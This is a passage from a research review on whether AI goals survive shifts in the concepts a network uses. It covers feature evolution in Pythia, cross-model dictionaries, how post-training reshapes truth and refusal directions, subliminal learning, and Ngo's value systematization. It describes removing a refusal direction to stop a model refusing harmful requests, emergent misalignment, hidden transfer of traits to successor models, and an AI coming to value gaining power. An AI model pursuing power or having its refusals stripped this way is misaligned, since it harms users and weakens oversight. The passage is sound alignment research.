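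In this theory, the network adds fine distinctions to coarse ones without replacing them, because each pattern's strength only rises towards its final value. A goal about minerals would therefore keep its meaning as the network learned to tell diamond from ruby. A goal attached to the early concept of diamond would have the same problem as a goal about "carbon" when an agent discovers isotopes. But the theory assumes linear layers, small starting weights and data that never change. Language models have nonlinear layers, so researchers have to check whether they learn in a similar order.

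### What appears and what moves

Most researchers who do this use Pythia, a family of open language models whose makers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, from step 0 to step 143,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 of these snapshots with a *crosscoder*. This is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary of features for all the snapshots, but a separate vector for each feature in each snapshot. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot. The paper covers two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

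Some features existed before any training, because of the random starting weights, and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning how often each word occurs and which words tend to follow each other. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports clear thresholds, in both training time and model size, at which features for particular subjects emerge. Stecher and colleagues found that the rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold in the first one percent of training.

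Simpler features tended to form earlier, though the pattern is loose. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding word formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognize a repeated sequence and help the model continue it mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features. The correlation between a feature's complexity and when it peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. This tendency agrees with the order that the theory of linear networks predicts, but a feature can be simple without being a coarser version of a later one.

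Features also changed direction after they formed. Around step 1,000, most turned nearly 90 degrees, and they continued to rotate, more slowly, for the rest of training. A goal tied to a fixed direction before that turn would soon have referred to something else.

Stecher and colleagues measured this separation between what a feature responds to and the direction that represents it in the model. They identified about 50 persistent features in each of two Pythia models. At step 1,000 of training, these features already responded to much the same text as they would at the end, but their directions were close to random compared with their final ones. The researchers then gave each persistent feature in the finished 160-million-parameter model its direction from step 1,000. The model's average loss in predicting the next token rose by about 1.4 bits. Removing the features raised it by about 1.3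 bits, so using the old directions was no better than removing the features.

A dictionary fitted at one stage may therefore fail at another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the last step of the 160-million-parameter model, where the model converts its activity into predictions. A dictionary fitted to the final snapshot described that snapshot well but failed on early ones. A designer who writes a goal early would need the opposite test, fitting a dictionary to an early snapshot and applying it to a later one.

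Designers could also train a new probe at each stage. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this for 12 concepts at 19 stages in the training of two Pythia models. The concepts included parts of speech, types of names and how common a word is. Probe accuracy usually rose steadily, so these concepts generally became easier to find. Because each new probe learned from labelled examples, the result supports Soares's idea of finding a goal term again from the original examples, but it doesn't show that an old probe keeps working.

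Wang and colleagues also measured how much training was acting on each concept. At each stage, they calculated the directions in which a small change in the model's activity would most affect its prediction error. A concept that occupies 10 of 1,000 dimensions would contain 1 percent of this sensitivity by chance. If it contains 8 percent, it is three doublings above chance. The researchers then subtracted the result for a control task, in which each word has a random label. If the control is one doubling above chance, the concept's score, called its *Concept Energy*, is 2.

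The first peak in this score came before the fastest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The score for parts of speech peaked once and then declined, while the score for how common a word is peaked early, fell, and rose again, ending high. Training can therefore keep acting on a concept long after a probe can read it. Designers might be able to use the score as a warning to recheck a goal term, though nobody in these experiments tried that.

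### What disappears, splits or merges

Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, were present in more than 60 percent of the snapshots. This figure understates how long the features lasted, because only 21 of the 32 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in just 66 percent of the snapshots.

Stecher and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven stages and counted two features as the same if their responses to 20,000 pieces of text had a correlation of at least 0.5. In the smaller model, 43 percent of the features that responded most broadly across contexts at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with only 0.6 percent of those that responded most narrowly.

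The tools may be part of the explanation. Stecher and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose found to vary most between training runs. If two autoencoders trained on an unchanged network share only 30 percent of their features, and the matches at each stage are independent, only about 0.2 percent of features would seem to survive the five comparisons from step 1,000 to the end. Both assumptions are rough, since the overlap depends on the model and some features are easier to find repeatedly than others. Even so, a narrow feature could appear to vanish without any change in the network. A crosscoder has the opposite bias, because its training discourages using two entries where one would do.

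A crosscoder can still split a single concept into several features over time. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed for only part of training, and as one disappeared, another took its place. When they tried dictionaries with 6,144 to 98,304 entries, the larger ones divided the same history into more features. After step 2,000, almost every snapshot had exactly one of these features. The researchers suggest that the concept gradually changed what it responded to, and that the larger dictionaries had room to give each version its own entry. The result can look like a network abandoning one concept for another.

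Stecher and colleagues found some evidence that narrower features develop under broad ones. They linked a narrower feature to a broad one when most of the text that activated the narrower feature also activated the broad one. In the smaller model, the persistent features and those directly under them made up 31 percent of active features at step 1,000 and 64 percent by the end of training.

However, the hierarchy doesn't consist of categories and subcategories, such as crystals and diamonds. One of its broad features responds to words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "However", but some of the features under it respond to fragments of lists or to paragraph breaks. In 99.6 percent of the connections, the two connected features shared fewer than half of their eight most activating words.

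A designer would also not want to build a goal on the persistent features. The researchers could describe 32 of the 51 in the smaller model with reasonable confidence, but removing these hardly affected its predictions. Nearly all the damage came from removing the other 19, although this estimate has a wide margin of error. Those 19 mostly respond to things like broken characters and fragments of web pages. Features can therefore last through training and matter to a model's predictions without being concepts that people care about.

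Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when each feature matters for a task. They gave Pythia-1B sentences in which it had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, and estimated how much worse it would do without each feature. They then calculated how a feature's total effect was divided among three stages of training. If its effects were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These are four of their results:

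| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model first relied on particular words and endings, and later on broader grammatical classes. This reverses the coarse-to-fine order but may not contradict it, since the broad classes were new and didn't come from splitting an older one. The shares don't measure the size of an effect, so the preposition feature could have a share of 0.99 and still matter little. The model's features kept changing between 4 and 286 billion tokens even though its accuracy on the task had stopped improving, so designers who watched only the accuracy would have missed the change.

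Bayazit and colleagues report that features merged in BLOOM-1B, a model trained on many languages. Early in training, the model had a feature for the main verb of English sentences only. Later it had features that worked across languages, including one for "boss" that responded to "chief" in English and "jefe" in Spanish. A goal that gave different values to the English and Spanish versions would need a rule for which value the merged concept inherits.

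The merging was uneven. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language and found that the overlap for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then grew between 55 and 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi overlapped less, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation. The researchers labeled the features by reading examples, and they acknowledge that such labels are partly subjective. Some older features may have faded as others replaced them, rather than merging.

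### Comparing separate networks

A seed AI might build a successor instead of changing itself, and its goal would then have to carry over to a different network. This would be easier if separate networks converged on the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

The numbers inside two networks are rarely comparable. Maiorca (2026) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, that networks trained separately on related data often share a geometry despite these differences. To uncover it, one chooses examples that both networks have processed and describes everything else by its angle to them. Suppose one network represents diamond as (1, 0) and ruby as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). None of the coordinates match, but the angle between diamond and ruby is about 37 degrees in both. With enough shared examples,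 one can translate representations between the networks without retraining them. The method requires knowing which examples correspond, and it can't reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the angles to those examples.

Comparing networks by their features is difficult because separately trained autoencoders find different features even in the same network. Ognev and colleagues avoid this problem by training a single dictionary for four language models. The models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, come from different developers, have about a billion parameters each and split text into fragments differently. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same dictionary entries.

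Autoencoders made separately for each model accounted for 83.1 percent of the variation in its activity on average, compared with 80.3 percent for the shared dictionary. When 128 entries were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four. A feature's strength in one model typically correlated with its strength in another at almost 0.8.

This agreement among the four models is partly a result of the method, because training rewarded the autoencoder for reconstructing each model's activity from the features of the others. The researchers therefore also froze the dictionary and fitted new encoders and decoders for models it had never included. One was Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after the dictionary was finished. The frozen dictionary described this model as well as an autoencoder made specially for it. This is better evidence that the dictionary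 isn't tied to the original four models, though the new encoder and decoder still had to be trained to use it.

Two models can share a dictionary entry but use it differently. Both might have a feature for diamonds, but one might use it to predict prices and the other to predict minerals. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature's relation to the input and its effect on the output, then compared the scores between models. They found average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. They describe the functional agreement as partial and say they have not established that a feature has the same causal role in each model. A designer who moved a goal from one model to another by copying the number of a dictionary entry would be assuming that it does.

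Finding the right entry would also be hard. Only about one in ten attempts to label a feature for a particular model produced a description the researchers counted as clear, although separate autoencoders did no better. Descriptions that were clear for one model often fitted the others. The researchers also searched for features from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier studies. They kept six features that responded in all four models, including an evaluative one that worked in two languages.

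Researchers disagree about how far separate networks converge in general. Ognev and colleagues cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models trained on similar data may come to represent it in similar ways, and a 2026 paper that contests how far this goes. Their own models were small, and the dictionary was trained on English web pages. The models had also all learned from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system that learned mainly from its own sensors and experiments.

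### Which kinds of shift have appeared

These experiments most strongly support a change of format, in which a concept keeps much of its role but moves within the network. Yudkowsky expected this kind of shift first, and the features that rotated in Pythia are a simple example. Concepts also became more specialized, and in BLOOM some seem to have merged. It is harder to tell how often one concept truly split, because using a larger dictionary also produces splits.

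None of these studies shows a network replacing objects with their parts, as when an agent gives up atoms for quantum fields. They could hardly have shown this, because each network learned from a fixed collection of text written by people who already knew about atoms and quarks. Such a network starts out knowing almost nothing and learns the concepts in its data, so it doesn't have to revise a mature theory because an experiment contradicted it.

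Some features faded or vanished, including those left over from the random starting weights and several that recognized particular word endings. But the models were trained only to predict text, and dropping features that predict poorly is part of learning to do that well. None of the models had a goal defined in terms of these features, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a network drops a concept on which its goal depends. To test this, researchers could tie an agent's reward to one feature, continue training on data that make the feature useless for prediction, and watch whether the agent stops, finds a substitute or starts pursuing the few cases in which the feature still responds.

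## When the concepts come first: goals in present-day language models

The networks in those experiments learned concepts from text and had no goal beyond predicting it. Developers of today's language models begin the same way. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict an enormous collection of text and picks up concepts such as happiness and diamond. The developers then teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, in *post-training*. Bostrom expected designers to need a goal before the system had the concepts for it. Developers reverse that order if they can attach a goal to concepts the model already has.

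### The case for the new order

John David Pressman, who writes about language models, thinks that Bostrom, who said a definition of happiness would have to end in memory addresses, imagined goals as discrete code in a traditional programming language. In 2014 nobody could say even in outline how to write "happiness" that way. A pretrained network learns from text to represent happiness as a pattern of numbers, long before it is superintelligent and while its developers can still change its goals.

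Developers can use these concepts without defining them or finding them inside the network. One way is to write a principle in ordinary language and have a model judge whether an answer satisfies it, which is roughly how Anthropic's Constitutional AI works. Suppose the principle is "the answer should be honest", and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. The developers can use $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, as the reward for that answer.

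This also helps with ontological shifts, because the goal is a sentence rather than an address in memory. A later judge that stores the concept of honesty differently can still read the same sentence. Soares hoped for something similar when he suggested going back to the original video of a stone. Ernest Davis proposed forbidding whatever a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. His proposal was unusable when he made it, but a developer could now type it into a prompt and get sensible answers in ordinary cases.

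Critics replied that Bostrom never doubted an AI would understand people. In one of his examples, a superintelligence with the goal of making us happy implants electrodes in our brains. It may know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is still the one they wrote. Pressman answers that this describes the AI after it is built. He argues that the programmers wrote a bad definition because they had no good representation of happiness to use then, and he thinks they could have one now.

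Pressman is right that this changes the problem, since the concept is available earlier than Bostrom assumed. But a network can contain a concept without designers having a way to make the network pursue it. Pressman himself expects bad results from simply training a system to get the highest score from a language model, and he says the problem has gone from practically impossible to "merely tricky".

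### A tongue for diamonds

For the diamond maximizer, Pressman rejects training an agent to maximize its experience of a network's concept of diamond. He looks instead at how animals find food. Tongues and noses detect sugar and fat chemically and are hard to fool. People can make very convincing films, but they still struggle to make substitutes that displace real sugar and fat. An animal can learn what food looks like and use taste to check. In the same way, a machine with a "tongue" for diamond could learn that a picture of a diamond on a screen isn't a diamond.

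A goal based on such a sense is a goal about sensor readings, so it stays defined when the agent's model of physics changes. It also tracks diamonds better than a goal based on camera readings, at least until the agent finds an easy way to stimulate the tongue. Pressman grants that any tongue can be fooled. He also points out that an animal can't count a chocolate bar twice once it has eaten it, whereas a machine could lick the same diamond forever. He leaves open how to reward the machine for collecting diamonds without consuming them.

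Pressman doubts that a working diamond maximizer would contain a single "maximize diamond" representation. Its goal would depend on the whole loop of sensing, learning and acting. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) similarly claims that a human value is not one concept, one plan or one piece of the brain. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a brief rush of warmth but not return to the habits that made up the friendship. If values are spread out like this, a designer who attaches a goal to one concept will capture only part of what people care about.

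### Rewards don't pick out a concept

Post-training normally rewards what a model does without specifying which of its concepts should guide its actions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes this ambiguity with a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that fits the trained agent's actions in the situations it met during training. This set may include the designers' intended goal, but it may also include many others.

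The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A better concept of coins wouldn't have solved this, because nothing in training favoured the coin over its location.

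The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale in language models. An answer that people reward may be honest, flattering or typical of a polite assistant, and a pretrained model has concepts for all three. A written principle narrows the choice, because a judge can give low scores to flattering falsehoods that it recognizes. But the principle affects the trained model only through those scores.

### Truth survives post-training better than refusal

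Even if training attaches the goal to the right concept, later training may change that concept. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained versions. They found a direction for truth by averaging the model's activity *h* on true statements and subtracting the average on false ones:

$$t = \bar{h}_{true} - \bar{h}_{false}$$

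They then used the base model's direction as a probe on the activity of the post-trained model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the old probe did about as well as one made for the new model:

| Test statements | New model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% |
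| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The old direction could also change the model's answers. To *steer* a model, researchers add a direction to its activity as it runs. Du and colleagues asked whether statements were true and measured *D*, the average probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If steering on false statements changes *D* to *D′*, its effect is

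$$\frac{D' - D}{1 - D}$$

A change from −0.6 to 0.68, for example, is an effect of 0.8. The base model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90 on the post-trained model, always within 0.04 of the effects of that model's own direction.

Refusal gave a very different result. Du and colleagues compared the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction for refusing. They removed this direction while the model processed 100 harmful requests, and added it for 100 harmless ones:

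| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| The post-trained model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version trained only on example answers | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect. It had more effect in the version trained only on example answers, where adding it made the model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but removing it still did not change how often the model refused harmful ones.

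Pretraining had already produced a concept of truth, while post-training added most of the refusal behaviour, since the base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests. Designers may therefore be able to find a concept early and still find it later, but have no early way to determine how the finished model will use it. Two concepts are too few to establish a general rule.

### When the direction for truth turns

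Some kinds of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, do move the direction for truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then tested false claims that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light. They compared three kinds of training:

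- *Persona fine-tuning* uses 300 questions with answers in character.
- *Character training* starts from a short written constitution for the character, trains the model to prefer answers that follow it, and adds descriptions the model writes of itself in that role.
- *Emergent misalignment* occurs when narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model's behaviour harmful much more broadly.

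The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The cosine between the new and old directions for truth is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The shift measures how far false claims moved on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Cosine | Shift of false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
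|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.82 to 0.97, depending on the comparison | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the models with persona fine-tuning were mostly playing a role, while the other two kinds of training changed the models more deeply. Character training, the closest of the three to giving a model aims through written principles, rotated the truth direction the most, by about 66 degrees.

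A designer who kept using the old probe would have missed part of the change. After character training, a newly trained probe showed that the model gave less credence to modern truths that the character's era rejected. The old probe didn't show this, even though the model denied such truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. But for emergent misalignment, the old probe detected a shift at least as large as the new one did. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may respond to how plausible or likely a statement is.

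A probe's accuracy may not reflect every change in a model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) fine-tuned an early snapshot of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, on three sets of text and measured how much random noise a probe could tolerate. The choice of text changed the tolerance but not the accuracy. For example, suppose one probe's examples all lie 4 units from its dividing line and another's all lie 1 unit away. Both probes are perfectly accurate, but noise with a standard deviation of 2 units makes the first wrong 2 percent of the time and the second 31 percent. Some of the measured difference may come from the overall size of the models' activity, which also affects how much damage a fixed amount of noise does.

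Old probes seem to remain more accurate late in pretraining, though the evidence comes from a different kind of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether OLMo3-7B would succeed at a task. On the model's 800k checkpoint, a probe from the 200k checkpoint ranked a success above a failure 76 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a new probe and 50 percent for chance. But damaging the model with noise lowered its actual score from 0.50 to 0.29, while the predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. If a goal relied on such a probe, the probe could continue to indicate success after the model had become much worse.

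A representation can even change without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affect claims about the conversation's topic, while general knowledge stays much the same. Steering with the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Designers who checked a goal term only after each round of training would miss these changes.

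### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can also give a model concepts that its base version lacked. Crosscoders, which other researchers used to follow features through pretraining, can compare the two versions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applied an improved crosscoder to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It found chat-specific features for false information and personal questions, and several for refusing different kinds of request. The standard crosscoder can make a shared concept look new, so earlier reports may have overcounted new concepts.

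Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, developed a version of the crosscoder that focuses on the differences between two models. They tried it on ten models that researchers had deliberately given narrow changes, such as false beliefs or emergent misalignment. It found directions that caused the new behaviour, and the researchers could use these directions to reduce that behaviour. Designers could run a comparison like this after each round of training and check any new feature close to a goal term. But the changes in the test models were already known, whereas designers would be looking for unplanned ones.

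### Models that help to build their successors

The seed AI's situation recurs when one model helps to build the next. Models already help to train one another. In the character training that Sturgeon and colleagues used, for example, one language model wrote the answers that another learned to prefer. If a model writes training examples for a successor or judges its answers, the successor's aims will partly depend on the earlier model's concepts, which the successor may outgrow. A judge that can't tell two kinds of carbon apart will reward both, and the successor will have to extend the goal when it discovers the difference.

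Designers could try to copy a goal term from one model to the next. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit a linear map between models, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probe. For example, if that probe were 90 percent accurate and chance were 50 percent, a transferred probe that kept 85 percent of the difference would be 84 percent accurate. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the steering direction kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe kept of its performance.

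The best direction for detecting a concept also differed from the best one for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker compared. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, and the concept "diamond" adds 1 to each. Both numbers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The best probe gives the noisier number little weight and uses the direction (1, 1/9). But reproducing the activity that a diamond causes requires adding (1, 1). A designer may therefore need one direction to check whether the model is representing diamonds and another to change how it acts on that concept.

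Finding a direction often gives little control over behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine behaviours in 18 models. Directions extracted without training averaged a score of 0.17, compared with 0.68 for an added vector trained to produce the behaviour. The two were almost equal at producing bullet points, but the extracted directions failed completely at making a model answer in French or speak like a pirate.

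Results for transferred steering directions are mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from small Llama 3 models usually had similar effects in a larger one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions that change the language of a model's answers worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors that improve mathematical reasoning on other versions of the same model. Several base models gained 28 to 74 percent as much from a later version's vectors as from their own.

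A successor can also inherit a tendency that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers steered a "teacher" model by pushing its internal activity in a particular direction, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. The student's activity shifted in the same direction, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait within 1,000 steps. This happened even with random directions, which suggests the student can copy a direction even if it doesn't represent anything. People checking the training data for a changed goal would see only numbers.

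### Many values under a few concepts

A model might also reorganize its values by itself. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* defines this as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did the same with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare.

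He describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, which means preserving existing values and goals. He gives no formula, but one can illustrate the trade-off by assigning each set of values the cost

$$\text{complexity} + k \cdot (\text{number of earlier judgements it changes})$$

Suppose an agent has five values, each with a complexity of 10, for a total of 50. A single broader value has a complexity of 15 but changes four earlier judgements, so its total is $15 + 4k$, where $k$ is the penalty for each changed judgement. The agent adopts the broader value if $k$ is below 8.75. The penalty applies only to judgements the agent has already made, so the broader value could agree with nearly all of them and still recommend something quite different in a new situation.

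Ngo worries that an AI might start with values that people mostly approve of, such as curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources, and come to see them all as examples of gaining power over the world. The result could also be good, since obedience and human morality might become "doing what the human would have wanted" in some ideal setting.

The change can happen without a discovery about the world. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter imagined a person who cares about a particular gear in a machine. If the person's picture of the gear was already accurate, the commenter saw no reason for their values to change when they learned what the whole machine does. Ngo replied with the example of a gear that repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. It may become hard to say which gear is the original, and "the gear that moves the piston" may be simpler to value. The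 person would then accept a replacement gear that they would once have rejected.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, *value concretization*. If an AI that values resources is fine-tuned in an environment where money is the only resource, it earns the same rewards by valuing only money. If valuing only money is simpler, the broader value may disappear. He doubts that AIs will simplify their values until they care only about some arrangement of molecules. Even a superintelligence will have concepts at many levels, so a value such as human flourishing might not be much more complicated for it to represent than such an arrangement.

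The evidence for systematization in AIs is thin. The closest example Ngo named is *grokking*, in which a network's performance on new cases suddenly improves long after it has stopped improving on its training data. Researchers usually explain this as a shift towards simpler solutions, but grokking concerns skills, not values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured ten kinds of value in several generations of Qwen models. Results clustered more tightly in later and larger models, which the paper calls "value crystallization". That is consistent with systematization, but it could equally mean that developers had trained the later models to answer more consistently. It doesn't show that a model had reinterpreted one value as a case of another.

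Emergent misalignment is also suggestive, because a model trained on bad medical advice seems to learn something much broader than a tendency to give bad medical advice. But in that case the new training supplied the harmful examples, whereas the AI Ngo describes would reorganize values it already had.

### Testing a split directly

An experiment could train an agent to pursue a coarse concept, make the concept split, and measure which part the agent follows. Researchers could build it around simulated stones:

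1. *Teach the coarse concept.* The agent learns to predict a world with two kinds of diamond, A and B, which behave identically in every test it can perform. A probe should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

2. *Attach the goal.* The agent earns rewards for collecting diamonds of either kind and none for glass. The researchers then stop all rewards.

3. *Force the split.* The agent gets an instrument that distinguishes A from B and trains only on prediction until a new probe can separate them. The part of the agent that chooses actions stays fixed, but uses the updated world-model.

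4. *Offer choices.* The agent chooses between A and B, and between each of them and glass. The second comparison shows whether it still wants diamonds at all.

The researchers should look at each agent separately. If half the agents always chose A and the other half always chose B, the average would be 50 percent, the same as if every agent were indifferent.

| Behaviour after the split | Likely explanation |
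|---|---|
| Every agent values A and B equally | The goal still covers the coarse concept |
| Each agent prefers one kind, but different agents prefer different ones | The result depends on accidents of training |
| Agents prefer whichever kind was more common in training | The goal follows the typical example |
| Agents value neither kind above glass | The goal has lost its referent |

To test the third explanation, the researchers would make A nine times as common as B for some agents and reverse the ratio for others. They would also need a control group that continues training without the new instrument, because extra training alone might change an agent's choices. In another group, they could also update the part of the agent that chooses actions, which would be closer to how developers fine-tune a language model.

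A version for language models could use an invented mineral. Researchers would fine-tune a model to favour the mineral in its decisions, then train it on documents explaining that the mineral is really two substances. The documents would have to avoid suggesting which substance is better, since a language model could easily pick up a preference from their wording.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the concept itself splits after training has attached a goal to it. The closest is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained agents to seek objects of a particular colour and shape and then separated the two features. It rated each feature using Elo, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. One agent strongly preferred its target's shape to the colour red, while another strongly preferred red and had only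 a weak preference for shape.

Some agents then learned to seek a second object. One that had first learned to seek a blue diamond shape still strongly preferred blue objects and diamond shapes, although it also valued the new shape. Another came to value its new target's shape much less than an agent trained only on that target did. Early goals can therefore persist and affect what an agent learns to want next. But the experiment separated two features, colour and shape, that these agents could see from the start, while a diamond maximizer that discovers isotopes has to divide what used to be a single concept.
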